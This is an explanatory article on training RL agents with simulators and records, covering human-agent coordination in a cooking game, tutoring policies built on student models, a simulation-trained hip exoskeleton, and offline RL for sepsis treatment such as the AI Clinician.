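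Forty people played 35 one-minute games each, one for every combination of seven methods and five original layouts. They did not know which method they were playing with. State Blocking had the highest average score on all five layouts and the fewest collisions per delivery. It averaged 2.9 deliveries, against 1.2 for self-play and 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play. Participants also rated it highest for how well they and the agent worked as a team.

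The low figure for Fictitious Co-Play calls for some caution because Kang and colleagues gave it 30 million steps of training, while Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion. A much simpler method called E3T came close to State Blocking, with 2.6 deliveries. E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that acts at random about 30% of the time. State Blocking also uses random actions, so some of its success may come from them.

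E3T's result also casts doubt on cross-play as a substitute for tests with people. Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than E3T on every layout in cross-play, but E3T delivered almost twice as many soups when playing with people. Agents trained the same way may share quirks that people lack, so an agent can learn to work well with one group but not the other.

These results do not contradict Gessler and colleagues. An agent that keeps working when a person takes an odd route is a better partner, and participants noticed. But the study used the original kitchens, where both players can see everything. Kang and colleagues also tested four agents that had to reach four different goals, a task that depends more on matching habits. State Blocking scored 957 in cross-play, while the other methods scored between 77 and 236. However, all the agents could see each other's positions, and no people took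 part.

### What one-minute games can show

A one-minute game is long enough to study a first encounter. It shows whether an agent blocks a stranger's way, spoils their soup or follows their lead, and results with people distinguished some training methods from others. It shows much less about how people and agents would work together over weeks. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn within a single game to keep out of a self-play agent's path. With more time, people might adapt so well that a rigid agent would score as highly as a flexible one, or they might tire of always being the one to move.

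The score can hide this adaptation. Yu and colleagues point out that people trying to score highly may simply go along with the agent's strategy. Someone who prefers cooking tomatoes but gives in and cooks onions can still get an excellent score. Free play and questions about preference reveal this better, so they are worth including even when the score is easy to measure.

Mistakes in the game also do little harm. A lost soup cost Strouse's participants ten cents, and two cooks who collide merely stop. Players can safely test an agent's limits, as some of Carroll's did, and the agent has little incentive to learn caution. A robot arm with the same habits could injure someone before it learned to give way. Kang and colleagues note that real-world use would require checking safety and whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over. If an agent cannot work with strangers in the game,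 that is good evidence against trying it where mistakes are more serious, but success in the game is weak evidence that it would be safe there.

Agents in the game also practise in an exact copy of the kitchen, and the designers know in advance how it is scored, so only the partner's behaviour is uncertain. Tutoring software and exoskeletons have to practise on simulated pupils and bodies, so errors in the simulator can also train them on false assumptions about how people learn or move.

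## Tutoring software and exoskeletons trained in simulators

A policy trained on a simulated pupil or body still has to work on a real one. Robotics researchers call this step simulation-to-reality transfer. It has worked better for one hip exoskeleton, a motorised brace that helps its wearer walk, than for most tutoring software.

### Fitting a simulated student

A student model is a program that predicts how a pupil's knowledge changes with practice and which answers the pupil will give. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a well-known example, treats each skill as either learned or not. It uses four probabilities per skill: that a pupil knows it at the start, that one exercise teaches it, that a pupil without the skill guesses correctly, and that a pupil with the skill answers incorrectly anyway.

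To fit the model, a program searches for the four probabilities that make the recorded answers of earlier pupils most likely. It can simply try every combination on a fine grid. The model then follows a new pupil by updating K, the probability that the pupil has the skill. After a correct answer,

K′ = K(1 − slip) / [K(1 − slip) + (1 − K) × guess]

and, because the exercise itself may have taught the skill,

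new K = K′ + (1 − K′) × learn

Suppose the fitted probabilities are 0.4 for knowing the skill at the start, 0.15 for learning, 0.2 for guessing and 0.1 for slipping. One correct answer raises K from 0.4 to 0.79, and a second raises it to just over 0.95. A common policy moves on to the next skill at 0.95, so this pupil gets two exercises. If the guessing probability were 0.3, the pupil would need three correct answers. Nobody can directly observe how often pupils guess, so a modest fitting error can change the amount of practice by half.

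The model can also simulate pupils using the same four numbers. A program randomly draws whether a simulated pupil has the skill, then an answer, and then whether the exercise taught anything. It can test a new policy on thousands of simulated pupils in seconds and count how many skills they have at the end.

More ambitious policies use the model to compare possible exercises. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught students German vocabulary with a model in which a word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. His program always presented the word most likely to become permanently learned. Compared with students who saw the words in random order, students taught by the program did 108% better and students who chose their own words did 53% better.

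Atkinson's model included forgetting, but a 2026 experiment that used only simulated students did not. In that experiment, a learned policy cut the number of steps to mastery from about 37 to about 25. It chose quizzes more often than teaching or reviewing because each correct quiz answer earned a point immediately. This would probably be a poor way to teach real students, because they forget.

### A fractions tutor that did better in simulation

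Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warn that simulations with student models can overestimate how well new ways of teaching work. They had seen this with a fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders, whose policy chose the next activity from 155 problems, groups of problems and videos. They fitted a student model to records from over 1,000 pupils who had worked through the activities in a partly random order, then used the model to find adaptive policies. One adaptive policy looked good in simulation, but a trial with more than 300 pupils found no significant differences between the five policies tested.

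A policy found by searching in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's errors, much as the simulated robots exploited errors in their reward models. Testing the policy in the simulator that produced it can't reveal this. Doroudi and colleagues therefore fit several student models to the same records and run every candidate policy on each. The results form a matrix, as in this invented example of average test scores:

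| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, derived from model A | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Standard sequence | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only one of the three models, Model A, predicts a gain (three points), so a trial would probably waste the pupils' time. The team applied the check to past work on the fractions tutor and on a concept-learning task, and found that it could flag policies likely to fail as well as policies likely to help.

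The team then used the matrix to choose a policy for another trial. Pupils on the standard sequence had completed about 48 problems each, while those on the other policies had completed 28 or fewer, partly because the standard problems were quicker. The new policy therefore gave the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the pupil had probably mastered. Several student models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

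In the trial, 220 pupils used either the new policy or the standard sequence. The average test score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the standard sequence. Pupils on the new policy improved slightly more from their starting scores, by 1.55 points compared with 1.32, but chance could easily explain the difference. If the groups were equal in size, the formula for comparing two averages gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

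The team traced part of the failure to how long the student models assumed each problem would take. Every model took these times from the earlier records, in which pupils had usually practised on many other problems before reaching the quick ones. When those problems came first, pupils took much longer on them. Because all the models shared this mistake, checking several of them did not catch it. The pupils also differed from those in the records, and the models later predicted a much smaller benefit for one school district.

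### Results from other tutoring trials

The disappointing results led the team to look for every controlled trial in which a learned policy had chosen the order of teaching activities. It found 41 studies in 34 papers and sorted their results into categories, which add up to one fewer than that total:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Learned policy beat every comparison policy | 21 |
| Learned policy clearly helped only lower-performing students | 4 |
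| Learned policy beat some comparison policies | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| Comparison policy won | 1 |

These results are less encouraging than they look because most of the positive ones came from weak comparisons. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit for all students or for the weaker ones, 17 compared the learned policy only with random order or with other policies that had no record of working well. About a third of the studies without such a benefit had comparisons that weak. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found a clear overall advantage, and four more found one for lower-performing students.

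Results depended heavily on the subject matter. In 11 of 14 studies on separate facts, such as foreign words, the learned policies beat all the methods they were compared with. Researchers in this area could build on decades of work on memory, and most students started with no knowledge of the material. When one topic depended on another, as in fractions, the learned policies never beat all the other methods.

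Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations*, relied less on a single simulator by using stored records to estimate how candidate policies would perform. They tested the best ones on 2,000 students playing an educational game. The adaptive policy raised achievement, measured by progress through the game's levels, by 32%, though this progress may differ from how much mathematics the students learned.

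A tutoring system with enough users can do without simulated students. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen and colleagues (2020) let a policy learn from people taking an online course, with no earlier course data. Schmucker (2025) used data from one million students to estimate the effects of more than 43,000 pieces of help, such as a paragraph shown after a wrong answer. An ordinary university course has far fewer students. According to Gao, Yang and Chi's *Get a Head Start*, researchers in that setting usually train a policy entirely on old records and deploy it directly to the next semester's class.

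### Inferring rewards from what students choose

A few good demonstrations can also replace a simulator. Islam used apprenticeship learning, which infers a demonstrator's goal from demonstrations and learns a policy for achieving it. The demonstrators were students using probability tutoring software. They could solve each problem themselves, study a worked solution or complete a partly worked one. Islam selected 53 good demonstrations based on the students' learning gains.

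Methods of this kind often assume that people choose an action more often the more valuable it is to them:

P(action a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b))

If students who have just made a mistake pick a worked solution 80% of the time and another attempt 20% of the time, the difference in value under the formula is ln 4, or about 1.4. The learning algorithm then looks for a reward that would produce such values, but many rewards usually fit. Students may pick worked solutions because they learn from them or because reading is less effort, and we can't always tell which from their choices alone.

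Students also differ in what they want. Islam's first method sorts them into groups while it learns a policy for each group. Suppose one group picks a worked solution after 80% of its mistakes and another after 30%. A student who picks one after seven of ten mistakes is about 22 times as likely to come from the first group as from the second, so that student's choices count mainly towards the first group's policy. The program updates the policies, sorts the students again and repeats. With the 53 demonstrations, this method predicted students' choices better than two policies trained by offline reinforcement learning.

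Islam's later methods allow goals to change within a session and use imperfect demonstrations. Adding weaker demonstrations made the learned policy worse unless the method also ranked them by quality.

A policy that predicts what successful students choose may not help other students, so a classroom trial tested one learned from demonstrations. Students made their own choices, and the policy overrode those it disagreed with. These students had higher test scores and learning gains than a group given the same types of problem without adaptive guidance. After adjustment for starting level, they also scored higher than students guided by a policy trained on a much larger set of records with conservative Q-learning, an offline method. The demonstration-based policy overrode students less than half as often as the Q-learning policy did.

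The advantage over the unguided group may come partly from letting students choose, since students in that group could not. The comparison with the other learned policy is more informative because both policies let students choose first. Islam used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction.

### Tuning an exoskeleton while someone walks

A hip exoskeleton pushes on the thighs with motors at the waist. A well-timed push saves the wearer effort, but a late one works against the leg. The best timing and strength vary between people, so engineers have used human-in-the-loop optimisation to find them. The wearer walks on a treadmill in a mask that measures breathing, and a computer uses the measurements to estimate energy use. The computer tries one motor setting after another and moves towards those that let the wearer use the least energy.

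Every measurement takes time because breathing responds slowly to a change in effort. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that trained the assembly robot, had people walk for five minutes per condition and used only the last two minutes of data. At that pace, testing six settings takes half an hour. They report that tuning can take more than 30 minutes per person just for walking. A new wearer or a new activity requires more tests, which the people who most need help walking may be least able to do.

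### A controller trained on a simulated body

Luo and colleagues replaced the wearer with a simulated body that has 208 muscles and 50 ways for its joints to move. Its muscles follow a standard formula:

force = F_max × [activation × f_L(length) × f_V(speed) + f_p(length)]

F_max is the muscle's maximum strength, and activation is how hard the nervous system drives it. The functions f_L and f_V describe how force depends on the muscle's length and on how fast that length changes, and f_p is the elastic pull of a relaxed muscle. The simulator then uses the laws of motion to calculate how the body moves under the forces from its muscles, gravity and the exoskeleton. It models the straps as springs and dampers because a soft strap transmits only part of the motor's push.

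Three neural networks train together. The first learns to walk, run and climb stairs by imitating ten seconds of recorded movement per activity, all from one person. The second learns which muscles to activate for those movements. The third controls the exoskeleton. It is rewarded for reducing the muscles' work while the body keeps its balance and follows the recorded movement, and for assisting smoothly and using little motor energy.

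Real exoskeletons and wearers differ from any one simulated version, so the team used domain randomisation. In every training episode, the simulator draws new values for the exoskeleton's mass, friction and sensor delay, among other properties, and for the strength of the leg muscles. The controller learns to maximise

average over random values μ of [expected total discounted reward in a simulator with values μ]

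Training took about 3,500 rounds of eight seconds each, or just under eight hours on one graphics processor. The finished controller needs only a motion sensor on each thigh. It reads the angles and speeds of both thighs a hundred times a second and does not have to identify the activity first.

The team then tested the controller on people without further tuning. Eleven people took part, eight in each activity, and the team compared their energy use with and without the exoskeleton.

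| Activity | Energy use without / with assistance (watts per kg) | Average saving | Range across wearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2.91 / 2.19 | 24.3% | 19.9–30.8% |
| Running | 8.25 / 7.19 | 13.1% | 7.6–20.8% |
| Climbing stairs | 5.54 / 4.66 | 15.4% | 8.7–25.7% |

Every wearer saved energy in every activity tested, even while carrying the 3.2-kilogram device. The result also supports the team's choice of reward, because the controller that reduced muscle work in simulation also reduced measured energy use. The simulator never calculated energy use, which would have required calibrating hundreds of muscles.

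The 11 wearers were able-bodied and aged 22 to 34. Nine had used an exoskeleton before, and everyone who ran or climbed stairs was a man. Luo and colleagues report larger savings than earlier studies of portable hip exoskeletons did, but those studies used different devices and people. Luo and colleagues did not also tune their exoskeleton to the same wearers by the older method, so their tests can't show how much benefit, if any, a wearer gives up by skipping that method.

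### Why a leg is easier to simulate than a lesson

The exoskeleton's engineers knew the form of the equations and were unsure mainly of the numbers in them. A wearer's muscles may be stronger or weaker than average, but the force they produce still depends on activation, length and speed. So the engineers could choose a plausible range for each uncertain number and train across the whole range.

Researchers disagree on the equations for simulating students. In one old model of word learning, a student learns a word all at once, so if all words are equally hard, the best policy is to present the word with the shortest current run of correct answers. In another, each presentation reduces the chance of an error by the same factor, so the best policy is to go through all the words in turn and ignore the answers. Randomising the parameters within either model would never lead to the other model's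 policy.

*Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (MacLellan, Stowers and Brady, 2023) tuned simulated learners to individual users of a fractions tutor. The tuning allows for differences between pupils, but the simulated learners still share assumptions about how learning works. The second fractions trial showed how such an assumption can fail.

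Engineers can also find errors in a body simulator sooner than in a simulator of pupils. They can measure whether an exoskeleton saves energy in a five-minute walk. A teaching policy's effect may take weeks to show up on a test, and by then pupils have also learned from their teachers and homework.

The exoskeleton simulator also relies on untested assumptions. Its simulated person keeps to one recorded style of walking, whereas a real wearer may resist the device or change gait in response to it. Known mechanics limit what a wearer might do but do not fully determine it.

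### When the first real trial is on a person

Luo and colleagues note that controllers trained in simulation usually perform badly on real machines, mistiming assistance or acting unsafely. Their own exoskeleton sometimes pushed against the wearer's movement for 0.04 to 0.08 seconds at a time because its soft straps let the sensors shift on the thigh. These pushes accounted for 3.5% of the device's mechanical work and made little difference to these wearers, but they could matter more for someone with weak legs or poor balance.

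Domain randomisation does not rule out such harm because it maximises average performance across simulations. Suppose one controller cuts energy use by 30% for four in five simulated wearers but raises it by 20% for the rest, while another cuts it by 18% for everyone. The first has the higher average saving, 20%, so training would select it. A controller can do well on this average, or satisfy a limit on expected cost, and still work badly for some people.

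The exoskeleton has safeguards outside the learned policy. Its motors can produce at most 18 newton-metres at the hip, roughly the torque from a 4.6-kilogram weight hanging 40 centimetres from the joint. If the range of the wearer's hip movement differs from the recorded movement by more than 50%, the controller switches assistance off. This prevents a wrong push but also withdraws support when the wearer may be stumbling. The team suggests a future version could help the wearer recover.

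People with impaired movement would trigger this safeguard more often, and the team says the current controller is not directly suitable for them. University of Michigan Robotics' *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* reported in 2024 that tests with older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy were at an early stage. For those tests, the engineers would need to simulate each impairment, with less data than they had for healthy walking and more variation between people.

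A bad teaching policy does no physical harm, but it can go unnoticed for longer than a bad exoskeleton policy. Someone wearing an exoskeleton feels a badly timed push and can stop walking, whereas a pupil can't tell that another order of exercises would have taught more. When researchers deploy a policy to a whole class at once, an error in the simulator may leave every pupil with a worse order of exercises for a semester.

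## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. If blood pressure falls dangerously low, doctors give fluids through a vein. If that is not enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They choose how much of each to give and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) reports that doctors still debate the balance between the two treatments. It also reports hospital mortality of over 40% for septic shock, in which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure.

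A learning system can't try out doses on sepsis patients, because a bad dose can kill. There would also be too few patients. By the usual formula for trial sizes, testing one fixed change that lowered mortality from 40% to 36% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, and a system that picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours has far more options to compare. Doctors do run randomised trials in intensive care, but these compare treatments they already consider acceptable.

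Offline reinforcement learning can learn from hospital records instead of trying out sepsis treatments on new patients. Because doctors treat similar patients differently, it can search the records for choices that tended to lead to survival.

### How the AI Clinician learned

A team led by researchers at Imperial College London published a system of this kind, the AI Clinician, in 2018. The team developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, from the public MIMIC-III database, and then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. Most of the records were therefore used only for testing, although Wighton wrote for the college, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system learned from about 100,000 patients.

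The team turned the records into a reinforcement learning problem in five steps:

1. It cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted similar steps into 750 states.
2. It divided the doses of fluid into five levels, including none, and did the same for vasopressors. This gave 25 possible actions.
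3. It gave a reward of +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. All earlier steps earned zero.
4. It counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and treated these frequencies as probabilities.
5. It computed the best policy for the resulting model by policy iteration. This procedure starts with a random policy, calculates its values, switches every state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes.

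The value of an action in the fourth and fifth steps is

Q(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where P is the observed frequency, R the reward on arrival and γ = 0.99. Suppose one dose takes 60% of patients to a state worth 70 and the rest to a state worth 20. Its value is 0.99 × (42 + 8), or 49.5. If a higher dose takes 80% to the better state, its value is 59.4, and the policy chooses the higher dose.

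The finished policy recommended less fluid than doctors had given and more frequent use of vasopressors. Doctors in the test hospitals gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The team estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

The figure of 84.5 is hard to believe if taken literally. Without discounting, it would mean that about 8% of patients died, and discounting makes the implied death rate even lower. 16.4% of the test patients actually died in hospital. The team's later claims were much more modest. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, Imperial College London's registry entry for a follow-up study, gives an estimated 10% relative reduction in the death rate, which would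 lower it from 16.4% to 14.8%.

### Why rarely tried doses look too good

Part of the difficulty is that a policy that picks the dose with the highest estimate tends to favor doses whose estimates are high by chance. Suppose that in one state 80% of patients survive whatever dose they receive, so every dose is worth 60, ignoring discounting. A dose with 400 records will get an estimate close to 60. If a dose has only five records, there is a 33% chance that all five patients survived, and its estimate is then 100. With five such rare doses, the chance that at least one has an estimate of 100 is 86%. The policy will usually recommend a rare dose even though it is no better than the others, and the inflated value will also raise the estimates for earlier states that can lead to this one.

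A neural network can make the worse mistake of estimating a high value for a dose that no patient in that condition ever received, like the seven o'clock reminder that the stretching app had never sent.

The AI Clinician's team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had used. That rule removes doses without records, but the five-record doses in the example would pass it. Another approach is to subtract a penalty that grows as the number of records n shrinks:

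penalised value = average return − β/√n

With β = 160, the score for the dose with five lucky records falls from 100 to 28, while the score for the common dose, which has 400 records, falls only from 60 to 52, so the policy now chooses the common dose.

Neural networks rarely see exactly the same state twice, so researchers can't simply count records. Conservative Q-learning, the offline method that Islam's tutoring study used for comparison, adds a penalty to the critic's training loss instead:

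α × average of [ln(sum over all actions a of exp Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The first term is large when any action has a high value, so reducing it pushes high values down. The second term pushes the value of the recorded action back up. An action that has a high estimated value but seldom appears in the records is therefore mostly pushed down. The weight α sets how cautious the result is.

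The penalty on rare doses also hides any that really are better, and a strong penalty produces a policy that mostly copies doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies a newer form of pessimism to the MIMIC-III sepsis records and reports, among other measures, how often the policy agrees with the clinician. High agreement is reassuring because it suggests the policy seldom recommends rare doses, but it can't be evidence of an improvement, since a perfect copy of the doctors would get the highest score.

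### Estimating the value of a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The AI Clinician's team used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would probably have chosen. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = product over all steps of [π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)]

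and the estimate is

value = (sum of wᵢGᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s, and Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward. Nobody knows the doctors' probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them from the records as well.

Now suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors give that dose half the time at each of 10 steps. Each step where the doctor's dose matches the policy's doubles the patient's weight, and any mismatch sets it to zero. The chance that a whole record matches is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 of 10,000 records affect the estimate. If nine of those ten patients survived, the estimated value is 80. One more death would lower it to 60.

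Longer records are less likely to match. Over the full 72 hours, or 18 four-hour steps, only one record in 262,144 would match, so even the 79,073 test admissions would probably contain no match.

To keep more patients in the calculation, the team evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This helps only a little. If the 1% is split among the other actions in the same proportions as the doctors' choices, a record that departs from the recommendations once counts 1/99 as much as a complete match. The 10-step example has about 98 such records, so together they add about as much weight as one more complete match.

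Few matching records also make the uncertainty hard to measure. The team used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the same patients and measuring how much the estimate varied. If all ten matching patients survived, every resample would give the maximum value and the estimate would look very precise. The team acknowledged that its bootstrap intervals might be biased.

The team built 500 policies from different clusterings of the records and kept the one with the best lower bound on its estimated value. That policy may have scored best partly by luck. Testing it on records from other hospitals guards against this and was a strength of the study, but it doesn't correct errors that both sets of records share.

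### Reasons for treatment that the records leave out

Importance sampling and policy iteration both assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival. Suppose a state contains equal numbers of milder and sicker patients, but the records don't show which are which. Whatever the dose, 10% of the milder patients and 40% of the sicker ones die. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, and they give a high dose to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the milder ones. The death rate will be 34% with the high dose and 16% with the low one, so the drug will appear to double the risk of death even though it has no effect.

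Learning treatment effects from hospital records usually requires assuming that the records include every factor that affected both treatment and outcome. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* considers this assumption rarely true, since a clinician's overall impression of a patient does not appear in the electronic record. Adding more records would make the estimates more precise without removing the resulting bias. The review advises treating most recommendations from these methods as hypotheses.

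This kind of hidden severity makes vasopressors look harmful, so it can't by itself explain why the AI Clinician recommended more of them. Other hidden reasons for treatment decisions have the opposite effect. When a patient is beyond help, doctors may stop vasopressors and turn to comfort care. In the records, stopping the drugs is then followed by death, which makes continuing them look more beneficial than it is.

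A system that mainly imitates doctors can also wrongly learn to stop treating the sickest patients. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call this toxic mimicry and report that standard evaluation can't detect it. They instead change a measurement in a patient's record and check whether the recommended dose changes as clinical guidelines suggest. One model recommended a lower vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis. A second model, which they trained with conservative Q-learning and restrictions on its actions, responded consistently.

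This audit can expose a dangerous pattern without putting a patient at risk. But it only measures agreement with guidelines, so a policy that improved on them might fail.

The AI Clinician's team had anticipated the problem of withdrawn treatment. It excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours of that time. This probably removed many cases of comfort care. But it removed only patients who died, so it may also have hidden some deaths caused by doctors stopping the drugs too early.

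A similar objection applies to the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. A patient who needs no vasopressor and gets none matches perfectly and will usually survive. Very sick patients receive large and changing doses, so the gap between the actual and recommended doses can be larger. Mortality would then rise with the gap even if the recommendations had no merit.

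### Coarse states and four-hour steps

The model reduces 48 measurements to one of 750 states. Two patients in the same state may need different doses, and the state does not record how each patient reached it. Using more states would separate such patients but leave fewer records for each decision. The team trained each policy on 13,666 admissions with at most 18 steps each, an average of no more than 13 records for each combination of state and action. Many combinations had far fewer because doctors favour a few doses in any state. For this reason, the team used no more than 1,000 states.

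The actions are also coarse, because a model limited to fluids and vasopressors leaves out the other treatments doctors control. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which uses sepsis as its running example. If doctors who start vasopressors early also give antibiotics early, the model may attribute the benefit of the antibiotics to the vasopressors.

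Four-hour steps can also make it hard to separate cause from effect. The team averaged repeated measurements within each step and recorded the highest vasopressor dose from the same step. If blood pressure falls in the first hour and a drug restores it in the second, the average includes the drug's effect. A policy may therefore learn from data in which the patient looks stable, even though the doctor was responding to an emergency.

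Laboratory tests raise a related problem. The records give the time when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician could use a result before the doctor had received it. When the team moved slow laboratory results four hours later, the estimated value hardly changed, rising from 84.5 to 85.1. This is good evidence that the timing of laboratory results had little effect on the estimate, but the check did not cover averaged measurements such as blood pressure.

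In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, critics also examined the treatments the policy suggested for individual patients, where an odd dose can stand out even if the average value looks excellent. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues then explained their system in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

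### When evaluation methods disagree

Whether a learned policy looks better than doctors can depend on how it is evaluated. The AI Clinician's team evaluated one fixed policy with 500 different estimates of how doctors choose doses. In 66.4% of these evaluations, the lower bound for the learned policy was above the upper bound for the doctors. The other third did not show this clear advantage, although the policy and the patients were the same. The team noted that its selection procedure discards versions with low estimates, which explains why the published version looked good. However, discarding low estimates does not make a high one more likely to be right.

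*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the shortage of matching records by training a critic for the new policy on the recorded steps, much as the assembly robot trained its critic on stored steps. Because it uses every recorded step, its estimate varies less from sample to sample. But it has to estimate values for doses that doctors seldom gave, so the errors about rare doses return.

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the estimator, even for very simple policies. It uses MIMIC-III records to compare always giving sepsis patients intravenous fluids with never giving them. The outcome is based on SOFA, a score of organ failure, and lower values are better. DRL is an existing estimator, and LURE is a new one that allows for actions missing from the data.

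| Policy | DRL estimate (95% interval) | LURE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluids | 66.29 (63.78–68.79) | 62.10 (60.16–64.04) |
| Never give fluids | 67.15 (62.42–71.88) | 68.63 (67.03–70.22) |

Always giving fluids is clearly better according to the LURE estimates, but the DRL estimates don't show which of the two policies is better. Nobody knows the policies' true values, so the table can't be used to determine which estimator is right. Each confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that its own method takes into account.

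One way to test an evaluation method is to apply it to a policy that should do badly. Luo's (2025) thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined learned sepsis policies with several evaluation methods and reward definitions, and included simple comparisons such as random dosing. If a method rates random dosing above the decisions of experienced doctors, its high rating of a learned policy is weak evidence that the policy is good. Luo also recommends evaluating groups of patients separately to find those for whom reinforcement learning may be most useful.

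### A narrower question about vasopressin

The OVISS study addressed only when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock. These patients usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn a rule for when to add it. According to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by the European intensive-care society, the researchers trained the model on 3,608 of these patients and tested the rule on the other 10,845, most of them from hospitals not used in training.

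Narrowing the question avoids some of the AI Clinician's difficulties. There are two choices at each step instead of 25, and once a patient has started vasopressin there is no further decision to match. The rule still differed greatly from practice:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time of starting, after shock begins | 5 hours | 4 hours |
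| Norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

These figures come from a summary for clinicians by Lesnick. They imply that for at least 56% of patients, the rule's recommendation on whether to give the drug at all differed from the doctors' decision. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 35%.

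That is a large effect for this drug. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading such studies, compares it with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together gave a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04 that includes no benefit. The OVISS result in the example above corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88. The guide advises caution but also explains why OVISS might be right. Earlier analyses suggest that the benefit depends on choosing the right patients and starting at the right time, which a trial that averages over all patients could miss.

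OVISS adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for starting or withholding vasopressin. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick calls the study interesting but would not change practice based on it.

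A randomised trial can test whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, without using a learned policy. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the VASSPR trial, which assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Both thresholds are within normal practice, and doctors can depart from them for individual patients. A better result with the lower threshold would support earlier use in general, but it would not show that choosing the moment for each patient works better than a fixed threshold.

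### From records to the bedside

Before testing the AI Clinician in hospitals, its developers examined its safety on stored records. They defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and counted how often the system and human clinicians made unsafe decisions in each. The system made fewer in three of the four. University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* reports that the team then retrained the system with a penalty for breaking safety rules, and that the new version was safer still in these situations. As with the Atari agents, a penalty does not rule out dangerous actions, so a doctor still has to check the advice.

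The first hospital study, XP1, ran the system in "shadow mode", meaning the doctors treating the patients did not see its suggestions. Its registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, records a favourable opinion from an ethics committee in January 2022 and a recruitment target of 15. Senior intensive-care doctors who were not treating the patients were to say what doses they would give, see the system's suggestion, and then answer again. They were also to rate the suggestion on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". This design can reveal technical failures and alarming doses at almost no risk to patients, but it can't show whether following the advice would help them.

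Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to move the system to the bedside, using dedicated computers in four intensive-care units, with a target of 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. At each use, the doctor would say whether the dose seemed appropriate, whether it would change the prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The last question is an easy way to test how far doctors trust the system, since no machine actually gives the dose.

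XP2 was planned to run from February to June 2023. Its registry entry, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), shows no update since February 2023 and gives the study's status as unknown, while a 2026 copy of the entry still lists it as not yet enrolling. Neither the XP1 nor the XP2 registry entry contains results.

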